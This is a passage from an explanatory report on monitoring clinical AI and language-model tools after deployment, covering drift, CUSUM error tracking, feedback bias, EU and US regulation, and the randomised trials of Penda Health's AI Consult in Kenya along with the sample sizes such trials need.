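- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change, as when the hospital opens a geriatric ward.
- **Label shift:** the condition that a model predicts becomes more or less common, as in an outbreak.
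- **Concept shift:** the right answer for the same patient changes, as when a new guideline alters the dose of apixaban.

The model can change too. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart. The second time, it chose a different answer to 25.5% of them, though some of that difference may be ordinary randomness.

Researchers disagree about whether language models drift in the same way as older medical AI. A model trained to predict sepsis from one hospital's records will get worse as the patients come to differ from those records. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that no one can assume this of a general language model, because nobody trained it for that hospital's patients. They expect its performance to vary with prompts, outdated knowledge and the setting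 where people use it. A vendor may also update the model without the hospital knowing.

This makes monitoring the inputs alone less useful. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a drop in performance. If a hospital opened a geriatric ward, the first test would detect the change in the data at once, but only the second would show whether the model's summaries had become worse.

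### Tracking an error rate with CUSUM

To track performance, the hospital can have pharmacists check a random sample of 200 summaries every week. At three minutes each, this takes ten hours. The sample has to include summaries that the automatic monitor passed.

If 2% of summaries contain a wrong dose, the pharmacists will find four on average, but chance alone will usually move the count between one and eight. A single week with seven therefore means little, while several such weeks in a row probably mean that something has changed. A *CUSUM chart*, short for "cumulative sum", adds up the excess from week to week. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites earlier work that used such charts to monitor clinical AI. The rule is:

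Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of faulty summaries in week t, and k is an allowance somewhat above the normal count. The sum S starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a long run of good weeks does not offset a later rise in faulty summaries. The hospital raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h.

Suppose the hospital wants to notice if the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, or from four to eight faulty summaries a week. It sets k at 6, halfway between the two, and h at 5:

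| Week | Faulty summaries (x) | x − 6 | Running sum (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | +2 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 9 | +3 | 6: alarm |

No week had ten faulty summaries, so an alarm set to go off at ten in one week would have stayed silent, even though it would give false alarms slightly more often than the chart. With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm about once every three to four years if the rate stays at 2%. If the rate doubles, the chart takes about three weeks on average to raise the alarm. A lower h would shorten that delay but cause more false alarms.

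The chart tracks the errors that reviewers find. If they always miss a third of the errors, the chart can still show a rise, though more slowly. But if the hospital replaces its reviewers or its LLM judge with more sensitive ones, the sum will climb even though the summaries are no worse. To avoid this, the hospital can have the old and new reviewers check the same few hundred summaries to see how far to move the baseline.

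### Pooling tools that share a capability

A hospital may use the same model for discharge summaries, clinic notes and instructions for patients. Kellogg and colleagues propose *capability-based monitoring*, which groups tools by what the model has to do, such as summarising or translating, instead of monitoring each tool separately.

In one imagined example, a hospital uses three summarising tools, each of which occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely for anyone to notice. Taken together, the errors turn out to occur when the input is longer than a certain length. The hospital then shortens the input for all three tools.

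Pooling the tools' samples helps because the combined sample is larger. Suppose reviewers normally find four errors a week in each of three tools' samples, and one week they find seven in each. A count of seven or more happens by chance about 11% of the time, so no tool looks suspicious by itself. But the total is 21 instead of the expected 12, and a total that high happens by chance only about 1% of the time.

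Pooling can also hide a fault in a single tool. Suppose one tool has ten errors and the other two have four each. A count as high as the first tool's would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but a total as high as 18 would occur about 6% of the time. A hospital would therefore need to check both the individual and pooled counts. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring, and that nobody has yet drawn up a full list of capabilities. They present a proposal rather than a trial, so it is unknown how often errors in practice follow the shared pattern.

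### Why complaints are a biased sample

Unlike random samples, complaints take no staff time to collect, but they reveal only the errors that users notice and bother to report. Users can miss many errors, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did with two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

Suppose a tool makes 200 errors in 10,000 summaries. Doctors notice a third of them and report one in ten of the errors they notice, so the hospital receives about seven complaints. A year later the tool makes 400 errors in the same number of summaries, but the doctors have come to trust it and notice only 15% of them. They still report one in ten, so the hospital receives six complaints, and the tool seems slightly better although it makes twice as many errors.

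In ChatEHR, only about 5% of users gave feedback on the answers, and two-thirds of it was positive. Feedback on summaries of a patient's history was 72.6% positive, yet the automated check found at least two unsupported statements in half of all summaries. A thumbs-up may mean that the summary was useful, or that the doctor did not check it. Shah, Ambers and colleagues suggest also tracking how often users open the source documents, since people may stop checking the tool's output as they get used to it.

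Complaints are still a good way to find kinds of error, including ones nobody thought to look for, but they are a poor measure of how common each kind is.

### Repairs to Hyperscribe after clinicians' feedback

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair process based largely on feedback from clinicians. The system, Hyperscribe, turns what is said in a consultation into entries in the patient's chart. Over three months, clinicians sent 107 pieces of feedback, which the team sorted by theme. The largest group, with 42 pieces, concerned missing or incomplete entries, such as a one-sentence treatment plan.

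Eight complaints concerned statements the software attributed to the wrong person. In one case, a patient had talked about her father's psychiatric problems, and the note presented them as hers. The team traced the problem to vague instructions in a prompt. It rewrote the prompt to distinguish the patient, the clinician and family members, and switched to a speech recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart. Complaints of this kind then almost disappeared.

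Error reports fell from 78.6% of the feedback in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. The repairs may well have helped, but these figures do not prove that Hyperscribe made fewer errors, because they are shares of the feedback, not of the notes. The share of error reports could have fallen only because clinicians sent more comments of other kinds. For example, 11 error reports would make up 78.6% of the feedback if clinicians also sent 3 other comments, but 29.7% if they sent 26.

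The number of comments may also be very small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 14 in September and 20 in December. Clinicians may have stopped reporting faults they had already reported. To show that errors fell, the team would have needed to check random samples of notes from both months in the same way.

The team tested successive versions of Hyperscribe on a fixed set of 823 cases, 736 of them from real consultations. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours, including training, writing scoring criteria for these cases. Each version then wrote ten notes per case. Running the models and scoring the notes cost about $3,600 per version.

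| Version | Median score | Score that a quarter of notes fell below |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| More structured output | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Detection by section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

The first three changes did not change the median. It jumped only when the team moved to newer models, and Shah, Hines and colleagues conclude that better models probably contributed more than prompts or output formats. The prompt changes may still have fixed faults that were too rare to affect the median, such as the mix-up about the father. A hospital checking whether a repair worked should therefore also score the cases the repair was meant to fix.

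### From a correction to a tested repair

In the earlier example, thirty wrong doses turned up in a month, nearly all after a change of dose. The right repair depends on where the error arises, which the logs should show:

| What the logs show | Repair |
|---|---|
| The model had the current medication list but copied the dose from an older note | *Prompt:* instruct the model to take doses only from the current list |
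| The search never fetched the current list | *Retrieval:* always include the list, whatever the search returns |
| The model had the right documents and clear instructions and still chose the old dose | *Retraining:* train the model on pairs of faulty and corrected summaries, or change models |
| The monitor flagged the dose, but doctors approved it anyway | *Interface or training:* show the draft next to the list, and explain the fault to the doctors |

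Kellogg and colleagues recommend adjusting prompts, tools and document collections before changing the model itself. Those repairs are quicker and easier to undo. Retraining can also cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses something it had learned. Guan and colleagues warn that this loss could affect rare conditions or particular groups of patients, where a hospital might take a long time to notice it.

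But a small change to a prompt can do damage too, as it did in the CREOLA study. A careful retest would therefore go through several stages:

1. **Keep some errors back.** Engineers use 15 of the 30 wrong doses to design the repair and the other 15 to test it. Otherwise they may write a prompt that fixes only the examples they have seen.
2. **Rerun the old tests.** The repaired system also processes several hundred cases that the old one handled correctly, to see whether the repair has spoiled any.
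3. **Run both versions side by side.** For a week or two, the new version drafts summaries of live cases that only the reviewers see.
4. **Release and watch.** The hospital keeps the old version ready, recalibrates the alarm threshold and restarts the CUSUM chart.

If the repaired system gets all 15 doses right in the first test, its failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 18%, because a system with that rate would pass about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The weekly samples after release are needed to narrow that range.

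For its fixed tasks, Stanford adds clinicians' verdicts on live outputs to the test cases so that the test keeps up with practice. If the verdicts come only from users who chose to respond, the test will overrepresent errors that people notice. Adding cases from random samples would correct for that.

### Legal duties to oversee and monitor

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight, so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The law specifically mentions automation bias. Its rules on post-market monitoring also require makers to collect and review experience with the systems in use, so that they can improve them and correct problems in good time (Recital 155).

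Neither duty binds anyone in practice yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The dates now are, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025):

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in listed fields. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

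Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement formally covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets the oversight rules. The monitoring duty is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it is delayed to the same dates. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*. That leaves makers of stand-alone systems three months to use them before the duty applies. Makers of medical devices can instead build on the monitoring plans that device law already requires, provided these protect people equally well.

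In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI tools only if they count as medical devices, and a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Device makers can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the changes they intend to make and the tests each must pass. Once it is approved, they can make those changes without a new application. The plan covers how to test a repair, but someone still has to notice that one is needed. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. NIST, the US standards agency, found repeated calls for more guidance on such monitoring.

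Utah has tried reducing human review in stages. In a trial with the company Doctronic, which the state announced in January 2026, an AI system renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Physicians were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they took effect. After that, the system could renew prescriptions in that class without a physician's prior approval.

Counting each class separately is sensible, because a system that handles blood pressure tablets well may handle blood thinners less well. But by the same calculation as for the AMIE chats, 250 renewals without a serious error would still be compatible with a serious error rate of up to 1.2%. At 10,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean 120 serious errors, so random checks would have to continue after the first stage.

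## Measuring the effect against no monitor and against human review

A monitoring log can record that pharmacists corrected thirty wrong doses in a month. To tell whether the monitor made patients safer, the hospital has to know what would have happened without it and whether ordinary human review would have worked just as well.

### What a correction hides

Suppose a monitor flags the 5 mg dose of apixaban, the pharmacist changes it to 2.5 mg, and the patient has no bleed. Without the monitor, the patient's own doctor might have noticed the wrong dose the next day, or the patient might have taken it for months without harm. Once the pharmacist has corrected the summary, nobody can find out which would have happened. A hospital that counts every correction as a prevented injury will overstate the monitor's benefit.

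Corrections can also make a system look worse than it is. If a program warns that a patient is about to develop sepsis and doctors treat the patient in time, the sepsis never appears and the warning looks like a false alarm. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which this kind of feedback made successful models seem to get worse. Engineers who retrained a model on such records could teach it to stop giving useful warnings.

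Saving every draft before anyone corrects it lets reviewers count the errors in both the draft and the final version. But estimating how patients would have fared with the uncorrected drafts requires a comparison group of similar patients treated without the monitor.

### Five designs, from weakest to strongest

| Design | What the hospital does | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the monitor on stored outputs that experts have labelled | How people respond to the alarms |
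| Planted errors | Adds known errors and counts how many the monitor or a reviewer catches | Whether real errors are as easy to catch |
| Silent mode | Runs the monitor on live cases but hides its alarms | How people respond to the alarms |
| Before-and-after comparison | Compares results before and after switching the monitor on | Whether something else changed at the same time |
| Randomised trial | Lets chance decide which clinicians or cases get the monitor | Effects on rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

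Most of the sensitivities and false alarm rates in earlier sections come from replays, such as the test of an LLM judge on stored Mayo Clinic chats. Replays require few resources, and several monitors can check the same outputs. But they cannot show how a conversation would have continued after the monitor blocked a reply.

Planting errors lets researchers know exactly how many there are to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that flagged nearly every sentence could have scored well, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. People may miss different errors than AI systems do. Physicians missed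 about two-thirds of the faulty drafts in Biro's test, but according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), they caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

Silent mode adds real cases in the proportions in which they occur. El Arab and colleagues cite a clinical prediction model whose performance fell markedly in its first silent trial.

In a before-and-after comparison, staff may improve for reasons unrelated to the monitor. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Without any assistance, they were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, after more practice. A company that had introduced a monitor between the two rounds could have credited it with the whole gain of 7.6 percentage points.

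A randomised trial avoids this problem because both groups have the same time to improve. Researchers usually randomise clinicians instead of patients, since a clinician who sees an alarm for one patient may remember it with the next.

In every design, someone other than the monitor has to count the remaining errors. CareGuardAI, by contrast, used the same scores to decide which answers to release and to define success. Human counts also vary. *One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written clinic notes, cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians probably missed some errors and the program may have raised false alarms, so the true rate is uncertain. A trial therefore needs to count errors the same way in every group, with reviewers who don't know which group a text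 came from.

### The four-arm comparison

To compare a monitor with both no monitor and human review, a trial needs four groups, or *arms*: neither check, the monitor only, human review only, and both. Take the earlier example of a model that makes 200 errors, here in 10,000 outputs, with a monitor that catches 60% of them and reviewers who catch a third. If every catch leads to the right correction, the number of errors left is:

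| | No human review | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| **No monitor** | 200 | 133 |
| **Monitor** | 80 | 53, if reviewers stay equally careful |

The first three numbers do not determine the fourth. If reviewers relax and catch only 10% of the errors that the monitor missed, 72 remain. If they stop reading unflagged text, they catch none of those errors. If the missed errors are easy for people to spot, fewer than 53 might remain.

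A hospital that already reviews every output would compare human review alone with human review plus the monitor, to see what the monitor adds. A hospital that wants to reduce human review would compare the monitor alone with the two combined. The trial should also record how much time each arm takes and how many correct statements it makes incorrect.

The arm with neither a monitor nor human review raises an ethical problem, because sending out unchecked summaries could harm patients. Researchers can instead use simulated patients or examine saved drafts that reviewers later corrected.

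### The studies that come closest

No published study appears to have compared all four arms using a runtime monitor on a language model's output in live use. El Arab and colleagues, who searched for studies up to February 2026, report that trials of clinical AI tools are growing in number but that there is almost no such evidence for the systems that monitor them.

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, came closest to the full design, but in social science research. They had AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose a question, analyse a dataset and write up the results. When the agents worked alone, 72% of 100 runs had a critical failure, such as a conclusion the results did not support. The rate fell to 16% when fixed code handled the data and a person had to approve the question, the method and the final paper. A further 80 runs, which tested the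 code and the human approvals separately and together, suggest that each helped. But the code prevented errors by doing part of the model's work instead of checking it as a monitor would.

Jain and colleagues tested three of the arms on 1,918 sentences. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of human workers was right on 80.6%. Combining the two, with workers judging only the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, raised accuracy to 89.3%. On those sentences, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%.

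Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the workers could also see the evidence the fact-checker had found. Showing them its verdict and confidence as well made them more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the later round, when the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing everything made them less accurate than working alone. The best combination can therefore change as reviewers gain experience. The study measured correct verdicts, not how many errors remained in a text after correction.

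Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, left out only the combined arm. A model rewrote ten invented CVs to suit particular jobs:

| | Unsupported claims per CV | CVs with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 6.80 | 96.7% |
| Prompt forbidding additions | 0.92 | 50.0% |
| Human review | 2.82 | 75.0% |

The human reviewer, Takano, removed every invented identity detail, such as a name, but only about half of the plausible new claims. The two safeguards left different kinds of error, which suggests that combining them would work better, but Takano left that test to future work. The automatic safeguard was an instruction to the model rather than a monitor that checked its output.

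*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) compared unedited model drafts with versions edited by physicians, but did not test a monitor. Seventeen physicians in Kyoto wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated eye patients, some from scratch and others by editing drafts from a small Gemini model. The unedited drafts scored 6.0 out of 10 for summaries and 5.3 for referrals, while the edited versions scored 7.8 and 8.0. Documents written from scratch scored 6.9 and 6.8. Human review improved the drafts, although a single specialist rated all the documents for each case.

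| Study | Neither | Automatic safeguard only | Human only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, fixed code | Yes | Yes |
| Jain and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takano | Yes | Yes, a prompt | Yes | No |
| Takayama and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Other studies compare people with and without an automatic aid, as the warning-light trial did. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked court filings with an AI assistant were faster and more accurate than people who checked them alone. Such studies can measure what the aid adds to human review, but not how well it would work without a person.

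### AI Consult: a model that monitors clinicians

AI Consult checks clinicians' decisions rather than a model's output, but it still has a signal, an alarm and a person who may or may not act on the alarm. Researchers have tested it in a large randomised trial that measured patient outcomes.

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has about three years of medical training. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name. The reply is a traffic light:

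- **Green:** no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a moderate concern, which the officer can choose to open.
- **Red:** a possible danger, in a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She believes she would have sent him home without the alert.

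### The 2025 study: fewer errors

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. (The paper's breakdown adds up to 39,579, apparently because someone swapped two digits in one group's total.) Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it.

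After a first month of adjustments, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%.

These rates depend heavily on the raters. When two physicians rated the same visit, their chance-corrected agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only 0.22. The physicians judged the care from the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

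The study also ran the software in silent mode for the other clinicians, checking their records but hiding the alerts. This let Korom and colleagues compare the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. At first, it was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how they compared with colleagues. Their share fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was also larger after the coaching began, at 13% compared with 4% in the first month. The alert figures rely on the tool's own assessments, but the error figures come from the physicians.

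Silent mode raises an ethical problem because it withholds safety warnings. One patient in the group without visible alerts, a young adult with chest pain, died after the software had raised several red alerts. A hospital that runs a monitor silently may need to show alerts when a patient is in immediate danger, even though this weakens the comparison.

The fall in errors did not produce a clear improvement in how patients felt. About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain the difference, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

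### The 2026 trial: no clear change in patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a larger test of patient outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Physicians who did not know the patient's group decided which cases counted.

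| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool than without it (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

Physicians reviewed the records of a sample of 2,000 visits and gave better ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of officers who used the tool. But the trial found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly, or in how officers treated high blood pressure.

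### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, yet the adjusted odds ratio favours it. This can happen when the two groups have different shares of patients from clinics with high failure rates. In an invented example with two clinics:

| | With the tool | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 failures in 3,000 patients (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
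| Clinic B | 9 in 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 in 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 in 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 in 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate by a quarter in each clinic, but the overall rate is higher with the tool because most of the tool's patients come from Clinic A, where failures are more common. An adjusted analysis compares patients mainly within clinics, so it shows the benefit.

The clinics in the Kenyan trial also contributed unevenly to the groups. Zimmerman supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group but only 9% of the other patients, while Umoja 1 supplied 7% of the AI Consult group and 16% of the others. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the individual officer but did not report raw failure rates for each clinic, so the uneven mix is a likely but unproven explanation.

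The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to little data. There were 196 failures among 103 officers, or about two each. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### What happened after 1,000 red alerts

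A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in another 42.4%, a total of 91.8%. They considered it at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2% of cases. These figures don't give the tool's positive predictive value, because advice can be safe and appropriate even if the officer's original plan was sound. They also don't cover dangers that raised no red alert.

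Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of their responses unjustified. Even if that includes all 195 cases of full compliance, the panel still faulted 521 of the 805 responses in which officers ignored some or all of the advice. Officers therefore often disregarded advice that the panel thought they should have followed.

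### How many patients a trial needs

The trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, a very large effect. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a smaller fall, from 2.0% to about 1.5%. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive result at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%:

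n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

The number rises steeply as the effect gets smaller or the outcome gets rarer:

| Fall to detect | Patients per arm, before clustering |
|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | about 2,300 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | about 10,800 |
| 2.0% to 1.74% (13% fewer failures) | about 43,000 |
| 0.4% to 0.3% (roughly the rate of deaths and hospital admissions) | about 55,000 |

*Clustering* raises these numbers further. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each additional patient adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their sample size by 1.5. For a fall to 1.5%, that gives 16,200 patients per arm. If 10% of patients are expected to be lost, the total for both arms rises to about 36,000, nearly four times the size of the trial.

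Such a trial would also need more officers. The factor of 1.5 was calculated assuming about 90 patients per officer, and it grows if each officer sees more. On the same assumption, 50 officers per arm could not provide as much information as 10,800 independent patients, however long the trial ran. It would take about 180 officers per arm, more than three times as many as Penda could supply.

Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The published paper gives a figure of more than 100,000 for detecting modest effects on rare events such as death and hospital admission.

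### Reading the null result

The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. By the formula above, with the same allowance for clustering, it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. It does provide evidence against a benefit as large as the one it was designed to find, because the confidence interval just excludes a halving of the odds of failure.

The 2025 results also give little reason to expect a large effect on patients. The 2025 study's raters found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most errors therefore did not lead to a failure within 14 days, probably because many illnesses seen in primary care clear up whatever the treatment. Even if treatment errors caused every failure, preventing 13% of typical errors would lower the failure rate only from 2.0% to about 1.74%.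 Detecting that difference would take about 43,000 patients per arm, before adjusting for clustering. The effect could be larger if the tool mainly prevents the most dangerous errors, but neither study shows that it does.

Patients' behaviour can also hide an improvement. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have wanted an antibiotic they did not need. If a monitor leads clinicians to refuse such requests, care improves, but more patients may seek care elsewhere.

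The tool might have helped more if officers had followed its advice more often. The panel's review of the red alerts and the stronger effect that Korom and colleagues found after coaching began both support this explanation. The trial offered no additional incentives to use the tool. A hospital that installs a monitor without training its staff to respond should therefore expect results closer to the trial's than to those of the coached clinicians.

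The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could exchange ideas. The trial began at the same clinics four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool's alerts. Penda also audits its clinicians' work, which leaves less room for improvement than at a clinic with weaker care.

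Another possible explanation is that AI Consult improves records more than treatment, which would fit a finding of better written plans with no clear change in prescribing. However, the prescribing comparisons covered few patients, and officers with the tool spent about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics. That was more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model, though the comparison leaves out other costs, such as staff and software.

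GPT-4o is now old, and a newer model might give better advice. But a better model would not by itself stop officers from disregarding the advice, since the panel already approved of most of the advice behind the red alerts.

A trial of a monitor for model outputs could be much smaller if it counted serious errors in the final documents instead of treatment failures. In the four-arm example, human review alone left 133 errors in 10,000 outputs, while human review and the monitor together left 53. Assuming at most one error per output, detecting that difference would take about 2,250 outputs per arm before adjusting for clustering, or about 4,300 if reviewers were less careful with the monitor in place and 72 errors remained. The trial could show that fewer errors reach patients, but not how many injuries that prevents.
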